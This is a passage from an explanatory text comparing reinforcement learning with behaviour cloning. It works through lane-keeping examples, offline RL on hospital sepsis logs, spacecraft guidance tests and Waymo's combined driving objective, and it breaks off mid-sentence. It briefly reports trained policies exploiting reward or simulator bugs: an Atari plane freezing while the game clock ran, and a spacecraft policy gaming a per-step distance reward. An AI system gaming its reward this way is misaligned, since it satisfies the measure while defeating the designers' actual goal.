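Training in simulation avoids the crashes, but the policy also learns from the simulator's errors, some of which are bugs. One of Pan and colleagues' tasks rewarded a plane in an Atari game for surviving without shooting, and some policies found a bug that held the plane still while the game clock kept running. Gigaflow's developers had to look for similar faults once the policy rarely crashed, because most of the remaining incidents came from coding errors, such as gaps of less than a millimetre between pieces of road.

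Other errors are unavoidable because nobody knows the real machine exactly. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the uncertain quantities between training runs so that the policy has to cope with a range of values. Sisask and colleagues varied tyre friction and multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Without these two variations, their policies steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. This test only transferred policies from one simulator to another, and a real car could differ in more ways.

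A single policy trained to suit many machines may not be the best for any of them. It can do better if it receives the true values of the machine's physical properties as inputs, as in Gigaflow, where each driver receives its own vehicle's responsiveness, but someone then has to measure those values on the real car. A policy with memory could instead infer them from how the car responds. Without either, the policy has to compromise, for example by using a cornering speed that suits both wet and dry roads.

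Randomisation also helps only with the quantities the engineer thought to vary. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow for training only on synthetic maps and with uniform vehicle dynamics. Gigaflow did vary each vehicle's size and responsiveness, but it used the same basic equations of motion for all vehicles and pedestrians.

### The lane car in a wrong simulator

Suppose an engineer trains the lane car with the cost 0.1x² + u², but the simulator wrongly has

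x_next = 0.8x + u.

In this simulator, the road slopes towards the centre instead of away from it, so the car drifts back on its own. Since the objective penalises steering much more than being off centre, the best policy steers very little. Repeating the previous section's calculation with 0.8 in place of 1.2 and the new weights gives a gain of about 0.14.

In the simulator, this policy multiplies the offset by 0.66 at every step, and the car soon returns to the centre. On the real car, the factor is 1.2 − 0.14 = 1.06, so a car that starts 10 cm off centre is about 1.8 metres off after 50 steps.

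The table compares this with four other training methods. The last two use domain randomisation, with the two drift factors equally likely and one fixed gain for both.

| Drift factor in the simulator | Weight on x² | Best gain | Offset multiplied per step on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (wrong) | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.06 |
| 1.2 (correct) | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 (wrong) | 3.8 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
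| 0.8 or 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.04 |

Correcting the simulator makes the car stable without any change to the reward. Raising the weight on the offset to 3.8, the value inferred from the demonstrator, also makes it stable, even with the simulator still wrong. Any weight above about 0.17 would be enough, but the engineer could not learn this from the simulator, where even a weight of 0.1 seems to work well.

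Randomising between 0.8 and 1.2 includes the real car's value and produces a stable policy. On the real car, that policy's cost is only 3% higher than with the best possible gain. If the simulator had been accurate, the cost would have been 52% higher than with the best gain. Randomising between 0.7 and 0.9 excludes the real car's value, and the resulting policy still lets the car drift away.

One careful measurement on the real car would reveal the problem, while more testing in the inaccurate simulator would not. The simulator predicts that a car left alone 10 cm off centre will move to 8 cm off centre, but the real car moves to 12 cm.

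## Learning from logged data without new trials

Hospitals and reactor operators often have no simulator they trust and nowhere safe to test a partly trained policy. But they keep detailed records of what people or existing controllers did and what happened next, and offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from such records alone.

Each entry in the log holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Behaviour cloning uses only the first two. Suppose that, of 100 patients with the same recorded state, 80 get treatment A and 24 of them die, while 20 get treatment B and 2 of them die. A cloned policy chooses A 80% of the time, or always if it picks the most common action. Offline reinforcement learning compares the death rates, 30% and 10%, and chooses B. This improves on cloning only if the two groups were equally ill before treatment.

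For a sequence of decisions, many offline methods estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. They repeatedly apply the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. This lets the learner combine parts of different recordings. Suppose some runs go from A through a junction E to a dead end, and others start elsewhere, pass through E and reach the goal. No run goes from A to the goal, but E gets a high value from the successful runs, so heading from A to E gets one too. Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?*, call this stitching. Their example from building control is a log of heating and cooling from several buildings, each with a controller that is poor in its own way.

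### Overestimated actions

The maximum in the update causes the main failure of offline learning. Suppose the log contains a hundred moments when the lane car was half a metre off centre. The driver corrected by 30 cm in half of them and by 40 cm in the rest. The cost is 3.8x² + u², as inferred earlier from the demonstrator. The demonstrator drives from the next step on. The learner fits a straight line to the total costs of the two corrections and uses it to predict the total costs of other corrections.

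| Correction | Times in the log | Estimated total cost | True total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 50 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 40 cm | 50 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 50 cm | 0 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 100 cm | 0 | 0.23 | 2.75 |

The learner chooses the correction with the lowest estimated cost, so it corrects by a full metre and moves the car 40 cm past the centre. (An underestimated cost is the same as an overestimated value.) A curve would fit better than a line here, but two distinct corrections are not enough to determine its shape.

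Ordinary reinforcement learning corrects this mistake through trial. The policy tries the metre, incurs a cost of 2.75, and the estimate rises. With a fixed log, the policy can't try it, so the error stays and the update carries it back to every earlier state that leads to this one.

Chance can also make an action look better than it is when the log contains it only once or twice. If ten rare treatments each save half of the patients who receive them, and the log has one patient for each, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one treatment looks perfect.

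Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found this problem in records of 19,275 intensive-care patients. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died anyway, so the log contained bad results for aggressive treatment and hardly any results for minimal treatment.

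### Staying close to the log

One group of remedies penalises unfamiliar actions. The penalty for an action that appears n times in the log is roughly proportional to 1/√n. In the lane example, suppose the learner adds 2/√n to each estimated cost and treats an untried action as if it appeared once. The penalised cost is then 1.59 for the 40 cm correction and 2.23 for the one-metre correction, so the learner picks 40 cm. It misses the slightly better 50 cm correction but stays within what the log supports. With a penalty of 1/√n, it would still pick the one-metre correction, so the result depends on the multiplier someone chooses.

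Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used method, gets a similar effect by pushing down the values of actions outside the log while it trains.

Other methods restrict the policy directly. A common form is

π(a | s) ∝ π_log(a | s) × exp(A(s, a) / α),

where π_log is the frequency of the action in the log, A is its advantage over the average action, and α sets how strict the restriction is. An action with zero frequency keeps a probability of zero, however good its estimate. With α = 0.1, the learner picks the 40 cm correction 86% of the time instead of 50%. With α = 10 it picks it 50.4% of the time, which is practically what a clone would do. And if the log contains only one action for each state, as it does for a demonstrator who never varies, a method that forbids everything else returns exactly the clone.

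### When it should beat cloning

Offline reinforcement learning therefore has little room to improve on behaviour cloning when the log consists of good demonstrations. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) worked out when it can still do better. They assume a finite set of states and a total reward of at most 1 per run. H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and N is the number of recorded steps.

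If the demonstrator is perfect and the policy starts from the same situations as in the log, no method can improve on cloning in the worst case. Any method's error can then be as large as about (number of states) × H / N. If the log contains complete runs of about H steps each, N is about H times the number of runs, so H cancels. This fits Foster and colleagues' finding that a longer task need not make a clone perform worse.

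Offline reinforcement learning can do better under three conditions:

- The starting situations change after the recording. Even a perfect demonstrator's log then covers the new task imperfectly.
- Only a few states are critical, meaning that only a few actions there are good enough. In a wide corridor almost any direction works, while a narrow doorway requires the right one. Rewards quickly identify acceptable actions in the corridor, whereas a clone tries to reproduce the demonstrator's exact choice.
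- The log is noisy but still covers the states that the best policy would visit. The bound on the error then grows with √H, compared with H for a clone of perfect demonstrations.

The second condition is less useful for safety than it seems. The proof requires several examples of every action in every state, and the gain comes entirely from states that are not critical. The two methods do equally well at the doorway, and there is no gain where every step is critical, as on a cliff edge.

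Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions with CQL on mazes, Atari games, a simulated hand and a simulated robot arm. The success rates for the arm were:

| Task | Clone, good demonstrations | CQL, same data, untuned | CQL, same data, tuned | CQL, noisy demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
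| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The noisy logs had as many examples as the good ones but included failed attempts, which reinforcement learning can use to learn what to avoid. Behaviour cloning doesn't benefit from failed attempts because it would copy them.

Untuned CQL scored below the clone on nine of the eleven maze, hand and arm tasks with good demonstrations. After tuning, which used only the log, it scored above the clone on eight, though some of these margins were within the noise of three training runs. The clones had an advantage because the researchers reported the best version of each one found during training. An engineer without a simulator would not have these scores to check whether the tuning had worked.

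### The AI Clinician

Hospital logs contain a lot of variation and many bad outcomes, so on this analysis they should suit offline reinforcement learning. The best-studied case is sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, with vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients in septic shock die in hospital, and the right balance between the two treatments is still disputed.

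Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy on 17,083 admissions to intensive care at one Boston hospital. They took these steps:

1. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. A clustering program sorted these descriptions into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible actions.
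3. Survival earned +100 at the end of the record and death −100, with a discount factor of 0.99.
4. They counted how often each action led from one state to another and left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. This kept rare treatments out of the policy.
5. They calculated the best policy for the resulting model, repeated the process with 500 different clusterings, and kept the policy with the highest cautious estimate of its value on held-out patients.

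They then evaluated the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other American hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors used them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

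### Importance weighting

No patient in this evaluation received treatment from the AI Clinician. Estimating a new policy's value from the records of an old one is off-policy evaluation, and the usual method is importance weighting. Each patient's record gets a weight,

w = the product over all steps of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

and the estimate is a weighted average of the outcomes. If the new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to choose the treatments a patient received, that patient counts double. Given enough patients, and states that include everything relevant, the average converges to the right answer.

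When a policy always recommends one treatment per state, the number of usable patient records falls quickly, because a record's weight drops to zero if the doctor departed from the policy even once. The table shows how many of 10,000 patients remain if doctors agree with the policy with a fixed probability at each step.

| Agreement per step | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 18 steps (72 hours) |
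|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 5,905 | 3,487 | 1,501 |
| 70% | 7,000 | 1,681 | 282 | 16 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 313 | 10 | fewer than 1 |

Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by evaluating a softened policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions. This changes little, because if the doctors were equally likely to choose either of two treatments, a record with the recommended treatment still counts about 2,400 times as much as a record with the other.

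Uneven weights also reduce the information in the records that remain. The effective sample size measures this:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 100, the estimate is about as reliable as one from 4 equally weighted patients. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), the effective sample for a sepsis policy was a few dozen out of 3,855 patients. The effective sample stays large when the policy agrees with the doctors, so Gottesman and colleagues expect such methods to be most reliable for refining existing practice.

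Predicting outcomes with a learned model removes the need for the weights but brings back the overestimation. In Gottesman and colleagues' earlier study, the model-based estimate of the learned policy's value was 70, even though a value of 50 would have meant that every patient survived.

### Confounding

A larger sample doesn't help if doctors acted on information that the states leave out. Hidden information causes the same problem in cloning. Suppose 1,000 patients are recorded as being in the same state, but the doctors can see that half of them are sicker. The drug helps both groups, but doctors give it mainly to the sicker one, so the drug can look harmful in the data.

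| Patients | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sicker | 400, of whom 40% die | 100, of whom 50% die |
| 500 less ill | 100, of whom 5% die | 400, of whom 10% die |
| All 1,000 | 33% die | 18% die |

A learner trained only on the shared state would withhold the drug, and importance weighting would rate that decision favourably because it uses the same states.

The finding that patients did best on the recommended doses has a similar weakness. Patients who get very large doses are usually very ill, and their doses are far from any moderate recommendation. Death rates would therefore rise with distance from the recommendation even if the recommendation were worthless.

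### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that in the original evaluation, a policy of never giving either drug or fluid scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that the evaluation leaves out the hard cases, because when a policy departs from what doctors do for dying patients, those deaths barely count towards its score.

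Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a no-treatment policy matches only untreated patients, who are the healthiest. They said the AI Clinician cannot have gained from the same bias because it gives more vasopressor than the doctors do. This explains the no-treatment policy's odd score but leaves some doubt about the method. Correct weighting should compensate for how ill patients are, so the score suggests either that the states don't fully capture severity or that too few very ill patients went untreated. Either fault could also distort the AI Clinician's score.

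The size of the reported gain is another reason for doubt, because halving deaths from sepsis by adjusting two treatments would be an extraordinary advance. A value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of roughly 8% or less, compared with 16.4% among the patients in the test.

The critics also objected that the reward depends only on death and so leaves out blood pressure, which fluids and vasopressors affect within hours. When Jeter and colleagues trained their own policy, it recommended no treatment for one patient through hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that this was a different model, trained on a narrower group of 5,366 patients, and that one case proves little. They also defended the reward because treatments that improve short-term measurements have sometimes worsened survival. Their defence of the reward is persuasive, but a single reward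 at the end makes it harder to tell which of up to 18 decisions mattered.

The critics have the stronger argument about the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one step, the average for that step can look normal, so the doctor appears to have given the drug to someone who did not need it. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is coarse.

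The two groups agreed that the policy was not ready for patients. To show that it stays within normal practice, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This rules out the most unusual treatments in those states. In the remaining states, nearly a third of the total, doctors had chosen the recommended action at most 5% of the time, so few records match the recommendation.

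### What a clone of the doctors recovers

A behaviour-cloning model trained on the same log learns how often doctors choose each treatment in each state. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that, overall, doctors in one set of intensive-care records gave no treatment in about 25% of steps and no vasopressor in about 85%.

Off-policy evaluation needs this clone because the doctors' true probabilities, π_old, are unknown and must be estimated from the data. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that errors in these probabilities can make the evaluation highly inaccurate. If doctors choose a treatment half the time and the clone estimates 40%, the weight is 25% too high after one step. If the same error repeats for fourteen steps, the weight is about 23 times its correct value. Komorowski and colleagues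 re-estimated the doctors' policy from 500 different clusterings of the data, and the AI Clinician's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of the clusterings.

The clone is also the natural baseline for the learned policy. Its value is easy to estimate because every patient in the log gets full weight, and it should do about as well as the doctors unless they relied on information missing from the states. A clone that always gives the most common treatment in each state is a useful second baseline, because it removes the variation between doctors without using any outcomes. If it scores as well as the reinforcement learning policy under the same evaluation, the policy's apparent gain comes from consistency or from a flaw in the evaluation.

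Simulation is a weaker check. When Komorowski and colleagues ran the doctors' policy in their model of patients, it predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This match shows that the model fits the treatments doctors usually gave, but the AI Clinician's advantage depends on treatments they gave less often.

### Tests on new patients

More data has not solved these problems. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated offline reinforcement learning for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using a registry of 129,000 patients. For one policy trained with CQL, the effective sample was 94 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. The largest single weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Two ways of calculating the result differed by 0.055, well above the study's limit of 0.02. They agreed to within 0.007 only after the researchers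 adjusted the reward for confounding. Both calculations still used the same records, so a confounder missing from the registry could bias them equally.

The sepsis evidence is retrospective as well. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they had evaluated the AI Clinician only on past patients, and the editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* identifies the lack of prospective studies as the main limitation of a later policy for fluids. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested whether the AI Clinician's suggestions changed prescriptions in 24 recorded patient scenarios. Such experiments cannot measure whether patients live longer.

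A hospital could first run a policy silently alongside its doctors, which would expose missing data and absurd doses without affecting anyone. Only a randomised trial would measure its effect on survival. If the AI Clinician really cut mortality from 16.4% to 8%, a trial of about 500 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a drop of two percentage points with the same probability would take about 10,000 patients, though a drop of that size would still save many lives.

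## Direct comparisons and combined training

Spacecraft engineers know the dynamics well enough to test two policies in simulation under exactly the same disturbances, whereas a hospital cannot treat the same septic patients twice, once under each policy. Holt, Origer and Izzo (2025) at the European Space Agency used such simulations to compare cloning with reinforcement learning in *Comparing Behavioural Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Guidance and Control Networks*. Cloning came closer to the optimum on some undisturbed flights, while reinforcement learning coped far better with most disturbances. Researchers in automated driving have tried to get both benefits by training one policy on demonstrations and rewards together, and the results depend on how they combine the two.

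### Four spacecraft tasks

Drones trained with reinforcement learning had already beaten champion human pilots, but spaceflight is far more predictable than drone racing, according to ESA's *Comparing Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning for Guidance and Control in Space* (2023). There is no air to disturb a spacecraft, and engineers can measure its thrusters precisely. They can therefore model the craft accurately enough to calculate optimal flights and train a network to copy them.

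Holt and colleagues chose four tasks, each with its own limits on the final position and velocity error:

- **GTOC 11:** reach a circular orbit around the Sun as quickly as possible, with an engine that initially provides about 1% of the acceleration of the Sun's gravity. The limits are 924,000 km and 500 metres per second.
- **Earth–Mars:** reach Mars within 349 days on as little fuel as possible. The limits are 577,000 km and 1,000 metres per second.
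- **Psyche:** descend to 1 km above an asteroid on as little fuel as possible. The limits are 2 km and 25 metres per second.
- **67P:** land on a comet on as little fuel as possible. The limits are 5 metres and 5 centimetres per second.

The researchers used both methods to train networks with three hidden layers of 32 units, or about 2,500 parameters. To generate demonstrations, they solved each task once with a numerical solver, slightly changed the values at the end of the solution, and calculated backwards in time from there. Every resulting path is also optimal, so they got between 240,000 and 400,000 demonstrations per task in seconds.

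They used PPO for reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on how the flight ended. The first reward penalised position and velocity errors separately, and the spacecraft often matched the target's velocity without getting near it. They changed the reward so that velocity mattered mainly close to the target. On the fuel tasks, they converted the remaining error into the fuel needed to correct it.

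Behaviour cloning took one to three hours to train, while reinforcement learning took up to about 24 hours. Reinforcement learning used 634 million samples on GTOC 11, compared with 40 million for cloning, but it used fewer samples than cloning on the other three tasks.

### Undisturbed flights

The fuel figures in this table follow from the spacecraft masses that Holt and colleagues report.

| Task | Numerical solution | Clone | Reinforcement learning |
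|---|---|---|---|
| GTOC 11 | 4.48 years | 5.0 days longer (0.30%) | 14.8 days longer (0.91%) |
| Earth–Mars | 366 kg of fuel | 351 kg, but arrived too fast | 389 kg |
| Psyche | 13.9 kg of fuel | 14.6 kg | 18.9 kg |
| 67P | 215 g of fuel | 199 g, but missed by 102 metres | 180 g |

On the way to Mars, the clone saved fuel by braking too little. It arrived at 1,501 metres per second relative to the target, well over the limit, so its apparent fuel savings are not improvements. The policy trained by reinforcement learning arrived at 380 metres per second, because its reward included the fuel needed for later braking.

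For Psyche, the paper's text gives losses of 0.12% for the clone and 0.84% for reinforcement learning, but its table gives 0.22% and 1.48%. Only the table's values match the masses listed beside them. The figures are worth checking against the 2026 journal version that ESA lists. Both sets of percentages make the losses look small because they compare the extra fuel with the spacecraft's whole remaining mass. The clone used 5% more fuel than the numerical solution, and the reinforcement learning policy used 36% more.

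For a landing on comet 67P, reinforcement learning found a better path than the demonstrator, a numerical solver. The solver's path circled the comet one and a half times, as seen from its rotating surface. The learned policy's path made half a revolution, took 11.6 hours instead of 15.7, and used about 16% less fuel. The researchers used the solver to connect the end of this path to the exact landing point and confirmed that the whole route was better than the original.

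The solver had stopped at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Every demonstration was a variation on that solution, so the clone had no examples of the shorter route. A more thorough search would have produced better demonstrations, but an engineer would have to suspect that a better solution existed before running one.

### Disturbed flights

Holt and colleagues then flew each network 200 times under each of four kinds of disturbance. These were changes to the starting state (up to 100,000 km and 50 metres per second in each direction for the Earth–Mars flight), interruptions to the thrust, errors in the measured position and velocity, and changes in thrust of up to 5% or 10%. In all but the first test, the network updated its command only at intervals, once a day on the interplanetary flights. The table gives the percentage of runs that met both limits, with the clone's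 result first.

| Task | Disturbed start | Interrupted thrust | Navigation errors | Thrust errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTOC 11 | 100 / 100 | 98.5 / 93 | 98 / 100 | 84.5 / 98.5 |
| Earth–Mars | 4 / 100 | 2.5 / 93.5 | 7.5 / 100 | 0.5 / 87 |
| Psyche | 22 / 100 | 64.5 / 92.5 | 82 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| 67P | 100 / 100 | 19 / 96 | 0 / 74.5 | 100 / 100 |

Cloning beat reinforcement learning on GTOC 11 when the thrust was unreliable, and matched it on 67P with disturbed starts and thrust errors. But navigation errors on 67P pushed the clone far outside the paths in its training data, and none of those runs succeeded.

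The 4% figure for the Earth–Mars flight exaggerates the effect of the disturbance, because the clone broke the velocity limit even without it. The position limit is more informative. With a disturbed start, the clone met it in 20.5% of runs, and the policy trained by reinforcement learning met it in all of them.

The clone's two perfect scores on 67P are hard to reconcile with its undisturbed flight, which missed the landing point by 102 metres when the limit was 5 metres. The disturbance tests may have used looser limits. Also, 200 runs without a failure are weak evidence of reliability for a spacecraft, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

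### How fair the comparison was

The two methods also used different training data. During reinforcement learning, the spacecraft started from varied states and took partly random actions, so the policy's training included correcting errors. The clone was trained on demonstrations spread around the nominal path, but these were all optimal flights without disturbances.

The difference was larger on the Earth–Mars task. Every demonstration ended where Mars would be at the end of the planned flight time. A disturbed spacecraft may arrive earlier, when Mars is somewhere else, and the clone had no examples of this. Reinforcement learning allowed any arrival time up to the limit, so its training covered many positions of Mars.

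The results therefore compare two complete training procedures, and part of the gap may come from the data. DAgger could produce a stronger clone by having the solver label the states that the clone reaches under disturbance. Holt and colleagues suggest adding demonstrations to the clone's data and starting reinforcement learning from a clone.

### Waymo's combined objective

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had already tested a combination on a large set of human driving. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of recordings from San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Their method, BC-SAC, maximises

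E[Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_t)] + λ E[log π(a | s)].

The first average is taken over the policy's own simulated driving and the second over the recorded human actions. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike PPO, can reuse old data.

The reward R covers only safety. It is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and the road edge, and becomes negative as the car gets closer. Lu and colleagues left everything else about good driving to the imitation term, avoiding much of the reward design that Knox and colleagues found error-prone.

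To find difficult scenes, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether an existing planner would have a collision or near miss in each segment. They then trained four methods on the hardest 10% of segments. The adversarial method was MGAIL, a variant of GAIL that uses the known equations of the car's motion. A segment counted as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. Route progress is the distance the car covered relative to the human driver's distance.

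| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Route progress, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination of imitation and reinforcement learning had 38% fewer failures than the best imitation method and 40% fewer than reinforcement learning alone. Across all scenarios, adversarial imitation covered more of the route than the combination, and its failure rate was 0.36 percentage points lower. That difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the two methods may be equally safe overall.

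These failure rates are still high. A failure in 2.81% of ten-second segments is about one every six minutes of driving, although some of those collisions would not happen with real drivers.

### Why the combination does not win everywhere

Most ordinary scenes have plenty of demonstrations, so a reward can add less. The simulator also favours imitation, because the other cars replay their recorded movements and don't react. The human's recorded path avoids these cars, but a policy that departs from it can be hit by a car whose real driver would have braked. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of BC-SAC and 40 of adversarial imitation. In 15 of the BC-SAC failures and 6 of the adversarial imitation failures, a replayed car ran into the policy's car after the policy had departed from the recorded path.

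The reward function also does not reward the car for moving forward. Slowing down often increases the distance to the car ahead and is not penalised, so only the imitation term encourages progress. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car went considerably farther without a major loss of safety, but a large reward made it less safe.

Training on difficult scenes explains only part of the result. After training on all the recordings, BC-SAC covered 95.3% of the route but failed in 3.35% of all scenarios, compared with 2.48% for adversarial imitation. The test sets also differ, because the difficult scenes came from separate recordings made at a different time.

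Adding behaviour cloning to reinforcement learning doesn't always improve results. In Canevaro and colleagues' tests, a combination of the two scored lower than DriveMLP, which used reinforcement learning alone.

### A cloned starting point

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to train a policy by behaviour cloning and then continue with reinforcement learning. The policy can already drive when the second stage starts, so it spends less time crashing and reaches useful states sooner. But the objective in the second stage doesn't include the demonstrations. If training runs long enough, the policy can lose any behaviour it learned from them that the reward doesn't cover.

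Suppose the clone in the lane example has learned the demonstrator's gain of 1.0, and reinforcement learning then continues its training in the inaccurate simulator from the earlier section. The gain gradually falls to 0.14, as it would from any other starting point, and the real car drifts out of its lane.

Even in an accurate simulator, the first PPO updates can damage the clone. PPO uses a critic to evaluate actions, and behaviour cloning doesn't train one. Suppose the critic initially predicts zero for every state. The advantage of an action then depends only on its immediate cost, 0.1x² + u², which is lowest when the car doesn't steer. The updates therefore weaken the steering, and if the gain falls below 0.2 before the critic improves, the car starts to drift. Training the critic first, while keeping the policy fixed, avoids this.

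In *Combining Supervised Pretraining and Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Low-Thrust Trajectory Design*, Schmidt (2026) converted 1,000 fuel-optimal spacecraft transfers between circular orbits into 100,000 records of states, actions and rewards. Schmidt pretrained both the policy and the critic on these records before running the policy in simulation. This pretraining is closer to offline reinforcement learning than to behaviour cloning because the updates use rewards rather than only copying actions.

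The pretrained policy reached a given average reward after about 100,000 simulator steps, compared with more than 800,000 without pretraining. But it had already gone through 760,000 updates on the recorded flights, and both policies made one update per simulator step, so the total number of updates was about the same. Pretraining reduced the number of flights needed, which matters when flights are expensive or dangerous, but it didn't necessarily reduce computation.

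Schmidt then tried a harder version with elongated orbits. The policy with the most data and the longest pretraining collected more reward than one trained on fewer demonstrations, but ended much farther from its target. The reward depended on the distance to the target orbit at every step, so approaching early could make up for missing at the end. Schmidt suspects that the policy was exploiting the reward, despite having been trained on good demonstrations.

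Starting from a cloned policy can also keep the search near the demonstrator's solution. On comet 67P, a policy cloned from the long route might never have tried the short one, because PPO explores only small changes to its current actions. Holt and colleagues did not test this.

### An added imitation loss

BC-SAC keeps the demonstrations in the objective throughout training, which gives the policy some protection against errors in the simulator. In the lane example, we can do the same by adding to the cost λ times the squared difference between the policy's and the demonstrator's corrections, summed over the demonstrator's run that starts at an offset of half a metre. With λ = 1, training in the wrong simulator gives a gain of 0.55 instead of 0.14, because the demonstrations come from the real car. The real car's offset then shrinks by about 35% at every step.

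With λ = 0.1, the gain is only 0.19, and the real car's offset still grows by about 1% per step. This growth again does not show up in the simulator.

The imitation loss also lowers the policy's reward when the simulator is accurate. The best gain for this reward on the real car is 0.49, but training with λ = 1 gives a gain of 0.66, which increases the driving cost by 10%. This change is useful if the demonstrator drives better in ways the reward can't express, but if the demonstrator has a bad habit, the policy keeps part of it however long it trains. Engineers can reduce λ over time, but this also removes the protection against simulator errors.

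The imitation loss applies only to recorded states. In other states, the policy depends on the reward and on how the network generalises from the recordings. Lu and colleagues intended this, since the reward is most useful where there are no demonstrations.

### A penalty for leaving the cloned policy

A related method keeps a fixed copy of the clone and penalises the policy for choosing different actions. The objective becomes

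E[return] − β × KL(π ‖ π_clone),

where the KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of methods that refine cloned driving policies, include a term of this kind in their general formula.

Unlike the imitation loss, the penalty compares the learner's policy with the clone's in states that the learner reaches. This stops the learner's policy from changing abruptly in states that no demonstrator visited, but it also penalises departures from the clone's actions there, which may be arbitrary.

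The sluggish lane clone, u = −0.1x, shows the danger. Suppose both policies vary their corrections randomly by about 10 cm. The KL divergence is then

(u − u_clone)² / (2 × 0.1²),

where u and u_clone are the two policies' average corrections in metres. At an offset of 1 cm, moving from the clone's correction to the demonstrator's gives a penalty of 0.004. At 50 cm, the clone corrects by 5 cm and the demonstrator by 50, and the penalty is about 10. The method resists the improvement 2,500 times as strongly in the state where the car needs it most.

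The penalty is therefore useful when the clone is good, but risky when the clone fails outside its data. Some methods slowly update the reference copy as the policy improves. CRAFT, by Yang and colleagues, uses a moving average of the policy as the reference. This lets the policy move farther from a bad clone, but the policy can also lose a good clone's behaviour through many small permitted changes.

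### A learned correction

Instead of changing the clone, an engineer can freeze it and train a second network to add a correction:

u = u_clone(s) + δ(s), with |δ(s)| ≤ c.

If the limit c is small, the combined policy stays close to the original. Suppose the lane clone has the demonstrator's gain of 1.0 and the second network can correct it by at most 2 cm. Even if that network always steers in the worst direction, the offset settles at no more than 2.5 cm.

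The same limit can prevent the second network from repairing a bad clone. With the sluggish clone, the offset grows by 10% at every step unless the correction removes at least that much. A limit of 2 cm is therefore enough only for offsets up to 20 cm. Raising the limit to 10 cm allows recovery from offsets of up to a metre, but also lets the second network do five times as much harm when it is wrong.

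A learned correction suits cases where the original controller is reliable but has a small, consistent error, such as one caused by a thruster that is slightly weaker than modelled. It can't turn a detour around a comet into a direct route unless c is so large that little of the original policy remains.

### Human preferences and takeovers

People can also guide reinforcement learning by judging behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Yang and colleagues describe methods that show the learner two possible paths for the same scene, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on such pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, it calculates

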